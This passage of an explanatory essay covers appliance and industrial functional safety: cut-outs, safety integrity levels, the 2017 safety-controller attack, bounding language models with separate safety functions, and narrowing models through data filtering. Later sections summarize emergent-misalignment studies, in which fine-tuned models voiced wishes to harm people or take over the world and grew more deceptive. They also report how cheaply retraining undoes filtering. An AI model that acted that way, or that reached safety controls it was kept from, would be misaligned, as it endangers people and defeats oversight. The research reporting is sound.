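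The door lock is harder to classify. The oven standard defines this kind of self-cleaning as heating the oven above 350 °C to remove cooking deposits, and someone who opens an unlocked door at that temperature can be burned without a second fault. Under the 2007 rule, the lock is therefore class C, but Intertek's guide associates class C with special hazards such as explosion and puts ordinary injury in class B. A maker can avoid the disagreement by adding a mechanical latch that stays closed while the oven is hot. A burn would then require both the software and the latch to fail, so class B would be right under both the rule and the guide.

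The burner control is class C on both accounts. A draught or an overflowing pan can put out the flame without any fault in the appliance. If the software then leaves the valve open, gas collects in the kitchen and may explode.

### Why most of the software need not be trusted

On this approach, an appliance's safety depends on a few simple protective functions. Let u be any series of commands that the rest of the software could issue, and let F(u) be what the appliance does once the protective functions have acted on those commands. With H as the set of hazardous behaviours, the appliance is safe if

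F(u) ∉ H for every u.

Nobody could test every command u, but testing the worst one is often enough. For overheating, the worst command is usually to leave the heaters on forever. If the cut-out prevents overheating in that case, it also prevents overheating caused by any bug in the timer, the display or the recipe menu. An oven maker could even let a language model choose the cooking programme, and the argument about overheating would still hold.

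The argument fails if the untrusted software can defeat the protective function. A faulty recipe menu might overwrite the memory that holds the cut-out's temperature limit, or keep the processor so busy that the cut-out's code never runs. The 2025 amendment therefore defines "software separation", in which functions interact only through defined data interfaces. A maker can achieve this with separate processors on independent hardware, or on a single processor with separate routines, dedicated memory, and checks on timing and errors. Separate processors cost more, but an assessor can confirm much of the separation by looking at the circuit, whereas separation on a shared processor depends on software.

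This approach also works only if a simple device can detect the hazard. A cut-out responds to temperature, a flame detector to flame, and a door switch to whether the door is closed. No comparable device detects undercooked chicken, and a toy with a chatbot inside could pass every electrical test and still give a child dangerous advice. Industrial engineers use the same approach for hazards that sensors can detect, but they grade the reliability of each protective function by safety integrity level.

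### Fires without a fault: Samsung's ranges

A cooker can also start a fire when every part of it works. In August 2024 Samsung recalled about 1,120,905 electric ranges in the United States because people and pets could turn on the front-mounted knobs by brushing against them. CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Slide-In Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2024), the official notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, gives these figures for the period since 2013:

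| Reported to Samsung | Number |
|---|---|
| Accidental activations | Over 300 |
| Fires involving the ranges | About 250 |
| Fires with extensive property damage | At least 18 |
| Injuries | About 40, of which 8 needed medical attention |
| Fires involving pet deaths | 7 |

That is roughly one reported fire for every 4,500 ranges. The actual rate may be higher, since owners don't report every fire. The notice doesn't compare these ranges with other makers' models, so its figures don't show how much worse the knobs were than usual.

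The hazard arose while the range was working within its scope. A person or pet turned a knob, perhaps by bumping it, and the range heated the element as specified. A cardboard box left on top could then catch fire at an ordinary cooking temperature, too low to trigger a thermal cut-out. Classifying the software would not have revealed the hazard either, because classification is based on what happens when a function fails, and no function had failed. The maker had to find the hazard earlier, by listing foreseeable misuse such as leaning on the knobs and storing things on the hob.

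Standards can also leave such cases out. IEC's oven standard covers hazards people commonly meet around the home, but it generally does not account for children playing with the appliance. Although it doesn't govern American ranges, it shows how assumptions about users can exclude people who will be in the kitchen.

Samsung offered owners free locks or covers for the knobs, which they had to request and fit themselves. Until then, they were to keep children and pets away, check the knobs before leaving home or going to bed, and keep the top of the range clear. According to Tom's Guide's *Samsung recalls over 1 million electric ranges due to fire hazard*, Samsung introduced a knob that requires a pinching action on new models in April 2024. The new knob protects even people who have never read a recall notice, because it doesn't depend on the owner ordering a lock and continuing to use it.

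Owners of Wi-Fi ranges could also turn on a phone alert that told them when a burner came on. An alert may help someone who forgot a pan, but not if their phone is off or they are an hour away.

### Connected appliances and botnets

An oven's heaters can only produce heat, but the computer that connects the oven to the internet can often run other programs and send messages almost anywhere. Attackers have long exploited such computers. In 2016 the malicious program Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers, largely by trying factory-set passwords. Attackers controlled these devices together, as a botnet, and used them to flood targets with traffic. One such attack hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many popular sites became hard to reach.

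Similar botnets were active in 2025 and 2026. BADBOX 2.0 consisted largely of cheap television boxes, some infected before sale, and criminals used them to route traffic through ordinary homes. Kimwolf also spread mainly through television boxes and could produce much larger floods of traffic than Mirai. Few of these devices were kitchen appliances, but a connected oven may contain a similar computer. A hijacked device can keep working normally, so its owner may not notice that it is attacking someone else.

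For appliance safety, the main concern is whether an attacker who reaches the network software can also reach the heaters. IEC added Annex U to edition 6 of the appliance standard to deal with unauthorised access and with failures in transmission. UL Solutions' *IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U*, a testing company's guide, sets out its main requirements:

- The maker must keep the software that handles public networks separate from the rest.
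- The appliance's safe operation must not depend on remote communication.
- Controls on the appliance must take priority over remote commands.
- Remote users or devices must identify themselves, prove their identity and have authorisation, with cryptography to protect the exchange.

The appliance must also cope with corrupted or incomplete messages. Annex U does not list acceptable cryptographic techniques, so the maker has to choose one and show that it is adequate.

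Whether an appliance needs all this depends on whether its software could affect safety. Annex U applies if the appliance can download software that affects safety, such as a new program for a self-cleaning oven, or receive data that does, such as different settings for a washing cycle. It also applies if the appliance can download other software that the maker has not separated from the safety-related parts. It does not apply if the appliance meets the safety requirements regardless of its software, so the maker of a connected kettle with a purely mechanical cut-out may have much less to prove.

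If an attacker takes over the network software of an oven that follows these rules, they can send a request to heat the oven to 220 °C. The cut-out still limits the temperature, the door stays locked during cleaning, and anyone in the kitchen can turn the oven off at the panel. These protections also work when the house is disconnected from the internet. But the attacker can still use the network software to flood a stranger's website with traffic, because separating the safety functions from the network software does little to protect other people's systems. Access controls make the takeover harder, but Annex U mainly covers the appliance's own safety and leaves privacy to other rules.

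These requirements are taking effect slowly. The IEC published edition 6 in September 2020, but makers may use it only with companion standards based on it, and the one for ovens appeared in August 2024. The responsible committee recommended that countries adopt the oven standard between August 2025 and August 2027, and older connected ovens will remain in use long after that.

An authenticated command can still start a fire, because an owner who preheats the oven from work may have forgotten a plastic tray inside. This is the same kind of hazard as a dog turning a knob and heating a burner under a cardboard box. The 2024 oven standard added requirements for remote operation of ovens. For hobs, it does not count a remote temperature change as remote operation if someone must confirm the change at the hob, where they can see what is on it before it heats up.

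## Industrial control: separating the safety function and setting its reliability

Chemical plants and refineries use an arrangement much like the oven and its thermal cut-out. A process controller adjusts valves, pumps and heaters to keep production steady. A separate safety system does one thing, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Appliance makers sort protective software into classes, but industrial engineers also calculate how likely the safety system is to fail when needed, and they set a limit on that probability before the system is built.

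Two international standards describe the method. IEC 61508 covers safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry. IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, lists chemicals, oil and gas, paper, pharmaceuticals, food and non-nuclear power among them.

### One function for one hazard

Under IEC 61508, each safety function must bring the plant to a safe state, or keep it in one, when a specific hazardous event threatens. "Close the gas feed when the vessel reaches 16 bar" would qualify, but "keep the plant safe" is too broad.

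Suppose a vessel can withstand 20 bar and normally runs at 12. A sensor measures the pressure, a small computer compares the reading with a trip point of 16 bar, and a valve shuts off the gas if the reading reaches that point. A spring usually closes the valve as soon as the valve loses power, so a cut cable stops production and leaves the vessel safe.

The trip point has to be well below 20 bar because the valve takes time to close. If p is the trip point in bar, r the fastest rate at which the pressure can rise, and t the time the whole function needs, the designer must ensure that

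p + rt < 20.

If the pressure can rise by 0.5 bar per second and the function takes four seconds, the pressure climbs another 2 bar after the trip and peaks at 18 bar.

The safety system normally has its own sensor, computer and valve because, as with the oven, one broken part could otherwise both create the danger and disable the protection. Keeping the safety function out of the process controller's program also spares engineers from having to reassess it each time they adjust the controller, which they often do for a new product or to save energy.

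A separate safety system can also shut down a healthy plant because of a faulty sensor, which is the industrial version of a false block. Many plants therefore fit three sensors and close the valve when any two read too high. One faulty sensor then cannot stop the plant or prevent a necessary shutdown.

### Three kinds of programming language

The computer in the safety system needs a program, and IEC 61511 distinguishes three kinds of language for it, which the consultancy exida names in *The Dos and Dont of SIS Application Programming*:

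- With a fixed language, the user can only set values, such as the range of a pressure sensor.
- With a limited variability language, the engineer connects ready-made blocks, such as comparisons, timers and votes, often in a diagram.
- With a full variability language, such as C or Java, the programmer can write almost any computation.

Most safety logic uses the first two. Control Design's *Which IEC 61131-3 languages are best for programmable safety controllers?* describes engineers connecting or configuring the logic through a simpler interface, with less manual coding than in C or Java.

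The vote among three sensors shows why a restricted language is easier to verify. Each sensor reads either "too high" or "normal", so there are eight combinations, and the valve should close in four of them. An engineer can try all eight. A C program could do the same job in a few lines, but C also lets a programmer write a loop that never ends or overwrite the memory that holds the trip point. A reviewer has to rule out such mistakes, and no method can decide for every program whether it will finish. A typical block diagram has no open-ended loops and runs from beginning to end once per cycle, so an engineer can find its longest running time by adding up the times of its blocks.

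A restricted programming language limits what a program can do because some operations can't be written in it. The choice of language also affects how much work it takes to comply with the standards. According to the consultancy Kenexis, using a full variability language means following more than a hundred pages of rules from IEC 61508, while IEC 61511 is enough for fixed program and limited variability languages.

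Engineers can still write wrong logic in a restricted language, for example by choosing the block for "below 16 bar" when the specification requires "above". The restriction on the plant's engineers also does not apply to the controller's system software underneath the diagram, which the manufacturer usually writes in a full variability language.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. For functions that the plant rarely needs, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function does not work when a dangerous condition arises. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it (exida, *Back to Basics 16 PFDavg*).

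| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

To choose a level, the company compares the risk without the safety function to the risk it will accept. Suppose the vessel's pressure would get out of control about once in ten years, and the company accepts a rupture at most once in 2,000 years. The safety function must then reduce the risk by a factor of at least 200, which requires level 2. IEC 61508 does not prescribe a level for each type of hazard. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the British notice of a draft third edition, bases that choice on detailed knowledge of the industry.

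### How the test interval changes the level

The failures that matter most are dangerous and hidden. A valve that has jammed open looks like any other open valve, and nobody notices until the pressure rises or someone tests it. Let λ be the rate of such failures per hour and T the number of hours between tests. If the valve works just after a test, the probability that it has failed t hours later is

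1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt,

where the approximation holds because λt is small. This probability grows from zero to about λT just before the next test, so its average is

PFD ≈ λT/2.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the same formula and its conditions. Repairs must be quick compared with the time between tests, and demands must occur at most once a year and at most twice as often as the tests. The limit of twice the test frequency comes from an older edition of IEC 61508.

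With one hidden dangerous failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the result is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044. Testing every three years triples it.

| | Yearly tests | Tests every three years |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of failure on demand | 0.0044 | 0.013 |
| Safety integrity level | 2 | 1 |
| Factor by which it reduces risk | 228 | 76 |
| Average time out of action | 38 hours a year | 115 hours a year |
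| Ruptures of the example vessel | One in about 2,280 years | One in about 760 years |

The same number is also the average fraction of time that the function is out of action, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. The hours in the table are based on this meaning.

The equipment is identical in both columns, but only yearly testing meets the company's limit of one rupture in 2,000 years. The function drops from level 2 to level 1 if the interval between tests exceeds 20,000 hours, or about 27 months. A plant that postpones its tests to avoid a shutdown can therefore lose a level even if its equipment hasn't changed.

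The formula also assumes that a test finds every hidden failure. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this overly optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test may require staff to upset the process deliberately, which can be impractical or dangerous. Staff may, for example, move the valve only partway, without learning whether it closes tightly.

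The Automation.com article *Safety* recommends a more accurate version that includes the share of failures a test can find. If that share is c and the system stays in service for L hours, the average becomes

PFD ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2.

Suppose the yearly test finds 90% of the failures and the system runs for 15 years. The first term is 0.0039 and the second is 0.0066, so the total is 0.0105 and the function reaches only level 1. The failures the test misses are only a tenth of all failures, but they contribute more than those it finds because they can stay hidden for up to 15 years.

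### When two valves fail together

A company that needs a higher level can fit two valves in series, so that either one can stop the gas. If they failed independently, both would rarely be broken at once. But the same dirt, bad batch of seals or maintenance mistake can disable both.

Engineers represent this with a fraction β, the share of failures that affect both valves. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets out the full formula. Without its terms for repair time and for failures that the equipment detects itself, it becomes

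PFD ≈ (1 − β)²(λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

With yearly tests and no shared causes, a pair of the example valves would have a failure probability of about 0.000026, which is level 4. If 5% of failures affect both valves (β = 0.05), the probability rises to 0.00024, which is level 3, and shared causes account for about nine-tenths of it. A third valve of the same type would help very little. A different type of valve or a different maintenance team might help more because it would reduce β.

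The value of β is usually an engineering estimate, because too few double failures occur in plants to measure it well. In the third edition of its standard, the IEC adds requirements on common-cause failures to the hardware part.

### Design errors and the 2017 attack

The failure rate λ covers parts that break at random times. A design error has no such rate, because it is present in every copy from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. One example is the low-pressure alarm that did not sound after the firefighting water had been shut off. Monthly tests would not have revealed the error if they had checked only whether the alarm detected low pressure. HSE's study of control-system failures found that specification was the most common primary cause, which suggests that such errors are too common to ignore.

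IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures by prescribing methods, such as reviews, tests and independent assessment, which become more demanding at higher levels. A claim to have reached a level therefore depends on both the calculated probability of failure and a judgement about how carefully people specified and built the system. According to IEC, the third edition separates the level that a function needs from the "systematic capability" that its development achieved. It also adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change to software has not broken something that worked before.

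Attackers can disable a safety system even when none of its parts has failed. In 2017 attackers entered the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, reached a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers, and loaded their own code into the controllers. Some controllers detected an inconsistency, went into their safe state and shut down the plant. The shutdown led investigators to the attack. If the code had worked as planned, the attackers could have disabled the protection and then driven the process into a dangerous condition.

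The redundant processors in each controller gave limited protection, because the attackers could load the same code into all of them. The restricted programming language didn't help, because the malicious code ran in the system software underneath it. The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, a strong limit by enforcement, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

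None of this changes the figure of 0.0044, which applies only if nobody is trying to make the valve fail. The third edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards, but IEC refers them to other standards, mainly the IEC 62443 series, for security measures.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety and reliability are different properties. Accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified, and making components more reliable would not prevent those accidents.

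Leveson gives the example of a computer-controlled chemical reactor. The programmers were told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it did as specified. But it had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air. No component had failed, but the instruction to leave the controls alone, though reasonable for most faults, was dangerous at that moment.

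Leveson therefore wants engineers to analyse the whole system, including its operators and managers, and to look for commands that are unsafe in some circumstances. For instance, an engineer would ask when holding the cooling flow constant is dangerous.

A functional-safety engineer could reply that a separate safety function exists for this situation. A temperature sensor with its own cooling supply would have responded to the heat, whether it came from a broken pump or a badly chosen instruction. The designers would not have needed to foresee the signal from the gearbox. Functional safety also starts with a hazard analysis and treats specification mistakes as failures that engineers must prevent. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, also refers to ISO 21448, a road-vehicle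 standard for hazards that arise from the limitations of a function that is working as intended.

The reply is convincing for hazards that designers have listed, that a sensor can detect and that a simple action can stop. It is weaker when the protective action itself causes harm. The reactor's relief valve probably saved the vessel from bursting, but did so by releasing the chemicals. Someone had to notice that relieving the pressure conflicted with keeping the chemicals in, because calculating failure rates would not have revealed the conflict. Leveson's method is therefore most useful for deciding which safety functions a plant needs, and the calculations are useful for deciding how reliable each one must be.

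### What the standards allow AI to do

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before modern machine learning. The vote on the final text of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The IEC 61511 set that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition of the main part, with a 2017 amendment.

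The most detailed treatment of AI so far is the technical report that India adopted, known internationally as ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose values they chose by hand.
- Class II is AI that needs additional methods, but for which suitable methods exist.
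- Class III is AI for which nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods.

The report also grades how the AI is used. At level A, the AI is part of the safety system. At level B, engineers use it only while developing that system. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the plant needs protection. At level D, separation ensures that the AI has no effect on the safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives no adequate approach for class III technology at levels A to C, but the existing standards are enough for every class at level D.

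According to the report, deep-learning models are more likely to belong to class II or III than to class I. A language model that decided when to close the gas valve would probably be in class III, so the practical way to use one in a plant is outside the safety function.

The draft third edition takes a similar approach. According to BSI, it applies to class I software, and to class II software if the developer also follows ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469. It does not cover class III software, but its integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs it, so a computer could have a safety integrity level even though the model running on it has none.

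The successor is still in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes a first part with requirements for AI within safety functions and for ordinary safety functions that keep an AI system safe. A third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains worked examples, and its comment period closed in April 2026.

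The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, including those of Australia, Britain and Germany, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

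The agencies still see uses for AI. Small predictive models already help detect equipment faults, and language models mostly work in business networks, on data exported from the plant. CISA recommends that the plant push this data out, so that the AI system has no standing access to the control network. Under the guidance, which is voluntary, if AI takes part in control, the operator should be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control, and a person should normally be involved in important actions.

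The advice to involve a person is the least certain part. A person can usefully review a maintenance plan over an afternoon, but is a poor substitute for a valve that must close in four seconds. CISA itself warns that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant without it. The technical report adds that human supervision sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can create new risks, as when a driver takes over from a cautious self-driving car without realising that there is ice on the road. Moon's error rate for emergencies is another reason to doubt human supervision.

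### Why a language model has no fixed failure rate

The calculation for the valve works because λ describes the valve. Valves of the same type in similar conditions wear out at roughly the same rate, and each one fails at an unpredictable time. A language model does not wear out. Its errors depend on what it reads. If q(x) is how often input x occurs and e(x) is the probability that the model gets it wrong, the overall error rate is

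Σ q(x)e(x).

The rate therefore changes whenever the inputs change, even if the model stays the same. A new product or a differently worded alarm can raise it. An attacker can search for an input on which the model nearly always fails and then send only that one.

Testing can measure a model's error rate only for a given mix of inputs. If a model handles about 680 randomly chosen situations without an error, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.0044, the figure for the valve with yearly tests. Running that many tests would take little effort, but the result holds only if the plant goes on producing the same mix of situations, and engineers have the fewest examples of the dangerous ones. The Bureau of Indian Standards report likewise concludes that statistical testing gives a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper bound, and that the interval depends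 on the test data resembling real use.

Repeating the test every year would not help with a model as it does with the valve. A technician can replace a valve that a test finds jammed, which returns the chance of failure to its starting level. A developer can respond to an error in a model by training it on more examples, but according to the report, examples added to reduce one risk may affect how the model handles another. Redundancy is also less useful because two copies of a model given the same input will tend to make the same mistake, so β in the formula for two valves would be close to 1.

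Engineers also often have no specification to check the model against, because in machine learning the training data take the place of written requirements. They therefore cannot trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement, as they could with the eight combinations of sensor readings.

### How a simple safety function bounds a language model

A plant can still use a component without a known failure rate if something else limits the harm it can do. Suppose a language model replaced the process controller of the example vessel and controlled how much gas was fed in. The original safety function would remain, with its own sensor, computer and valve. As with the oven's cut-out, engineers would not need to predict the model's commands, because the valve would close at 16 bar regardless of them.

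The bound still depends on how often the model lets the pressure get out of control. The earlier calculation assumed that this would happen once in ten years. If it happened once a year, the same valve with the same yearly tests would allow a rupture about once in 228 years, far more often than the company's limit of once in 2,000 years. In the worst case, the model would push the pressure up constantly, and the vessel would rupture as soon as the valve failed. With one such failure per million hours, that would happen about once in 114 years, if frequent use did not wear out the valve faster.

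The company can fix this without improving the model. Two valves with a β of 5% would reduce the risk to about one rupture in 4,100 years, even if pressure rose dangerously every year. Engineers can also count how often the valves close, and can switch back to the old controller if that happens too often. CISA's advice to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems would cover this.

A plant could also restrict the model's commands before they reach the equipment. The technical report describes a "safety cage", in which ordinary software calculates the range of acceptable commands and blocks anything outside it. According to the report, very tight limits can defeat the purpose of using AI, because the AI then does little more than copy the limiter. It also notes that limiting individual commands may not be enough, because a process can continue toward danger after the command changes,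 as the vessel's pressure does while the valve closes.

These protections work only if the model cannot alter them. A model that could change the trip point, or log in to the workstation that programs the safety controller, would have the same access the attackers had in 2017. The plant should therefore give the model no connection that can write to the safety system.

Replacing the controller also means repeating the hazard analysis. Engineers listed the plant's hazards for a controller that ran the process in a few familiar ways. A language model might find a cheaper recipe that never exceeds 12 bar but produces a toxic by-product, which a pressure sensor would not detect.

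## Making the model itself narrow

External safeguards restrict what a language model does but leave its abilities unchanged. A developer can also try to reduce the abilities themselves, so that the model, like a kettle, can do little beyond its intended task. A cleverly worded request could not get such a model to perform a task it had never learned.

A model's abilities are stored in its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, and no group of them is labelled "cooking" or "programming". Developers therefore have to narrow a model indirectly, and they have six main methods.

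| Method | What the developer does | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | Trains a new model only on data for the intended function | Some skills are hard to learn without broader data |
| Data filtering | Trains a new model on broad data without the unwanted subject | A new training run, and some loss in neighbouring subjects |
| Removable modules | Steers unwanted skills into separate parts during training, then switches those parts off | A more complicated training run |
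| Pruning | Deletes parts of an existing model and retrains the rest on the wanted task | Unwanted skills may survive |
| Distillation | Trains a small model to imitate a larger one on the wanted task | Needs a good teacher and a lot of data |
| Unlearning | Trains an existing model to do badly on the unwanted subject | Cheap to do, but further training soon reverses it |

Fine-tuning is missing from the table because it adds a skill without reliably removing any others.

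### Why fine-tuning leaves a model broad

When a supermarket fine-tunes a model for its recipe assistant, the training rewards good answers about soup but does not penalise the ability to write Python. Most of that ability therefore remains, though the model may become less likely to show it.

Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over the abilities a model already has, a result cited in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). A little more training on a related task can bring a hidden ability back, even in a model fine-tuned to refuse off-topic requests.

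Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a study in which such fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5%. A firm that fine-tunes a model to narrow it may therefore slightly weaken its safety training without removing any of its old skills.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on examples of code with security flaws. Its answers to unrelated questions then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although nothing of the kind appeared in the training examples. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

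The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, so the flaws in the code mattered, not just the narrowness of the training.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 models with downloadable weights. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another model score the completions. When trained on secure code, one model completed the betrayal sentence with "end the friendship", but when trained on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun.

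GPT-4o again became misaligned, with a rise of 23 percentage points on a test of deception. Only two of the 12 other models became misaligned in both training runs, and both models had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more became misaligned in one of the two runs. Emergent misalignment is therefore real but far from universal, and a developer who tests a small model may wrongly conclude that a larger one is safe.

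It also tends to appear late in training. In the seven runs where it occurred, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before their other behaviour measurably worsened. Stopping at that point kept at least 90% of the task performance in five of the runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem by saving copies of the model during training and testing each one on unrelated questions.

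However, early stopping does not always remove the tendency. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of their early-stopped models behaved about as well as a model trained on secure code, but another behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes similar results for other remedies. Three of them made misaligned behaviour rarer, but it still appeared when the prompt contained particular cues, some of them harmless.

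Researchers still disagree about the cause. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some think that fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character the model had already learned to imitate. Others point to the intentions that the training examples imply, or to the training process itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the effect varies across questions and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear. This may eventually help testers choose their questions. For now, a developer who has fine-tuned a model on one subject still has to test it on many others.

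### Training on narrow data alone

The most direct way to make a model narrow is to train it only on the task it is meant to do. Michaud and colleagues tested this approach on an artificial puzzle about odd and even numbers.

The puzzles can be pictured as questions about a row of 64 switches, each on or off. In a simple puzzle, the answer is "odd" if an odd number of four particular switches are on, and "even" otherwise. The network has to work out from examples which four matter. There are four simple puzzles, each with its own four switches. In the composite puzzle, the answer depends in the same way on all 16 of these switches together.

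The composite puzzle is extremely hard to learn directly. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 switches from 64, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has found 15 of the 16 switches still does no better than guessing, because the last switch changes the answer half the time.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the composite puzzle alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. They trained another 40 on a mixture that included the four simple puzzles, and 27 learned the composite one, although it made up only a fifth of their examples. These 27 probably succeeded because they first learned to answer each simple puzzle and then combined the four answers, which reduced a problem with 16 switches to one with four.

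If useful skills are built up this way, a developer who wants a strong narrow model may have to train it on broad data first. A recipe assistant needs to read ordinary sentences, convert units and understand what "until golden" means, and it may learn these skills poorly from cookbooks alone.

But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and do not know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They note that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. Protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences, do not need to either. Narrow training seems most practical for tasks that have their own kind of data and do not require conversation.

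### Filtering the training data

A developer can keep most of a model's breadth and leave out only a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology related to biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in their training data and how strictly it had been filtered.

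The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and cleared almost half. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

When the filtered models evaluated each answer separately, they did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject. They did somewhat better when they compared the answers side by side, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

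Removing whole documents is crude, since an article about hydroponic vegetables may mention *E. coli* in only one sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant tokens and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

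With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with roughly 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not its knowledge of other sciences or the humanities.

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for habits. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. They suspect that a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes from almost any text, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from relatively few documents.

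A filtered model can also use knowledge that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about the removed subject. An agent with a search tool could find such passages on its own. Filtering therefore limits the knowledge stored in the model but not what the agent can look up, so the agent's scope also depends on which tools it has.

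### How much retraining a filtered model withstands

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further on a subject that was filtered out of its original training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. Their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

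They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone able to run a hundred can probably run several thousand. The larger obstacle may be finding good training material. The biology texts and test questions in their experiments came from a project that cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filtering would take less than $100 of computing, if suitable text were already available. Their own experiment used protein models, which learn patterns in proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained with and without virus proteins in the data.

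Filtering worked as intended at first. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at predicting missing parts of viral proteins and about as good on other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models also became much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The filtered models improved only about 36% as much on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on other proteins.

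Retraining the largest filtered model on the missing families restored almost all the lost performance for between $47 and $79 of computing, and smaller models cost less. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain, but the low cost is unlikely to be due to chance.

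Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, strengthened filtering, again using medicine as the stand-in. They filtered out medical documents and, at regular intervals during training, added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
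|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

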